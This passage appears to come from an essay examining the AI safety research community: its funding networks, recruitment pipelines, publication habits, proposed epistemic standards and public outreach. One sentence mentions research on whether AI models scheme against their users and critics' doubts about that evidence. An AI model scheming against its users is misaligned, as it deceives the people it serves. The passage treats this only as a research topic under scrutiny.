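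The other two were research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed says members post research on web forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. In a prize competition, a funder chooses the question and the judges decide what counts as a good answer. Gleiberman describes a contest that offered students up to $15,000 for a short essay about *The Precipice* and sent a free copy to anyone who asked. The contest gave entrants a reason to read the book whether or not they won.

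Ahmed and colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another. For example, a student might read a forecast on a forum, write a prize essay about it, turn the essay into a paper and then use the paper to apply for a fellowship. At each step, an existing member of the community may be judging the work. Their account therefore explains the field's persistence better than one based on money or ideas alone.

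The study's claim to have found one coherent community is weaker, because people who receive money from the same fund are bound to look connected. Ahmed also says that most of the people she has interviewed are very earnest, but not all of them consider themselves effective altruists or believe in longtermism. Some wore effective altruist merchandise while telling her that they didn't identify with the movement and just liked the community. Some of the fund's grants went to computer science professors who wanted time off from teaching and, she says, hadn't looked into the beliefs behind the fund. It isn't clear that these professors had adopted the values of the funding network they had joined.

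The team also chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth. This let them describe AI safety in more detail, but it means they can't show that AI safety is unusual. Economists, for example, also read the same journals, hire one another's students and award one another prizes. In Hendrix's podcast, Metcalf cites the team's paper as evidence of a funnel that pulls scientists and policy experts towards a very specific ideology. To show that AI safety does more than other fields to attract talent, he would need to compare its recruitment with that of AI ethics, climate policy or national security.

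### Who checks the work?

A later response, Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), examines the community's methods rather than its members. Navaie argues that safety researchers need stricter standards than most AI researchers because they are trying to show that something terrible won't happen. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time may be excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1% could be what a safety researcher is worried about.

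In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, and four reported how systems performed in the worst case or under attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. With a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone but plans a study of at least 30 with a second coder.

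The result about replication has a more basic problem, which is that a new paper will rarely cite a replication of itself, because other researchers usually can't replicate a study until they have read it. A fairer test would look for attempts to replicate safety papers two years after publication, and compare them with attempts to replicate other machine learning papers. If attempts were at least as common for safety papers, any lack of replication would be a problem in AI research generally.

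Navaie proposes eight principles, with a scoring guide that funders, publishers and laboratories could apply. This is a practical answer to Ahmed and colleagues because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the community is too close-knit. A written standard makes it easier for outsiders to see whether friends have checked one another's work well.

### Is the field insular?

The field's social ties are close. Transformer describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and go out with one another, and who often depend on the same few donors. Its example is METR, which tests advanced AI models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and it also hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so it helps pay for criticism of a field it supports.

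Close ties can save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to consider someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". But talented strangers lose out, and a team of friends may share the same blind spots. The AI professor David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

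Some of the drawbacks are visible in the research. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, reinvent methods that others published years ago. Other researchers have compared work on whether AI models scheme against their users to early studies of language in apes, in which scientists overinterpreted what they saw. They noted that a small, overlapping group of authors had written most of the scheming papers. They thought such a serious claim needed more careful evidence, though they didn't dismiss the danger.

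Avoiding journals is weaker evidence of insularity, because machine-learning researchers of all kinds now post their papers online first. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Publishing only on LessWrong is stronger evidence, because many of the people best placed to find a mistake will never see the work there.

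Universities have become much more interested in AI safety. Krueger says that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students. *Math for AI safety*, published in September 2026, offers mathematicians a collection of open problems and encourages them to start with one whose language they already know. It also points them to a library of computer-checked proofs, with verdicts on proposed solutions.

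That library answers part of the charge of insularity well, because a computer checks a stranger's proof the same way as a friend's, and contributors don't need connections to have their work verified. But people still choose which problems to include, and a correct theorem may have little bearing on the AI systems that companies build. The invitation also refers mathematicians to MATS and SPAR for mentors, and to Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, for money. It lists the British government's AI Security Institute too, so the familiar donors are no longer the only route into the field.

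The field has also gained influence outside universities. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* (2026), Ahmed says that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety, and that philanthropists pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms. She worries that readers will mistake these people's views for a consensus among experts. Her concern is reasonable, but being on a list of influential people doesn't show that someone's views are typical or mistaken.

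Members disagree about how much they should try to reach the public. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a broad movement would drop existential risk in favour of more popular causes and damage the field's reputation for expertise. Sherman thinks the field needs people worried about their jobs or their children as allies. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares long treated public persuasion as a distraction but have recently put much more effort into it. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

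Staff pages and published CVs could show whether the field is opening up to outsiders. A researcher could list everyone who joined 20 safety organisations and university groups in 2022 and in 2026, and record how many had previously been through a student group, a fellowship or a job at an effective altruist organisation. If the share had fallen, outsiders would be joining by other routes. If it had stayed the same while the number of professors grew, the field would have expanded into universities mostly through its existing members taking jobs there.
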